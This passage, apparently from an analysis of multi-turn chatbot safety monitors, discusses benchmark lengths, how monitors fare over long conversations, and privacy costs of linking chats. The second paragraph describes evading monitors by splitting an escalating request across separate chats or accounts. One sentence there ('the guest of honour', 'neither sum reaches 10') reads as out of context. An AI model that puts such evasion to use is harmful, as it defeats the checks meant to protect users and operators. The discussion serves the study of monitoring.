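Few of these tests are as long as the conversations that people worry about most. PSYCHOPASS stops at eight turns, SaFeR-Steer at ten and the grounding pilot at 12, while TRACE's turn-by-turn results stop at seven. A monitor that works at turn 10 might miss an escalation at turn 100 because the important messages are a tiny part of what it reads. It might also flag more harmless conversations, because each user has had 100 chances to set it off. A researcher could measure the first problem by placing the same escalation at the start of some long conversations and at the end of others, and the second by counting false alarms per conversation in a set of equally long harmless ones.

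An attacker can also split a long conversation into several short ones. If the guest of honour asks the first three questions in one chat, the next two in another and the last in a third, neither sum reaches 10. TurnGate and TRACE could miss this too, because each reads only the current conversation. An operator would have to link the chats through the user's account, and even that would fail against someone with several accounts.

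Linking chats gives a monitor more evidence, but it also gives the company a longer record of what each person has said, and a false alarm in one chat could affect how the user is treated in later ones. OpenAI's safety summaries keep that record small and temporary, but they mainly protect users in distress, who, unlike someone trying to evade a monitor, have no reason to hide their history from the chatbot.
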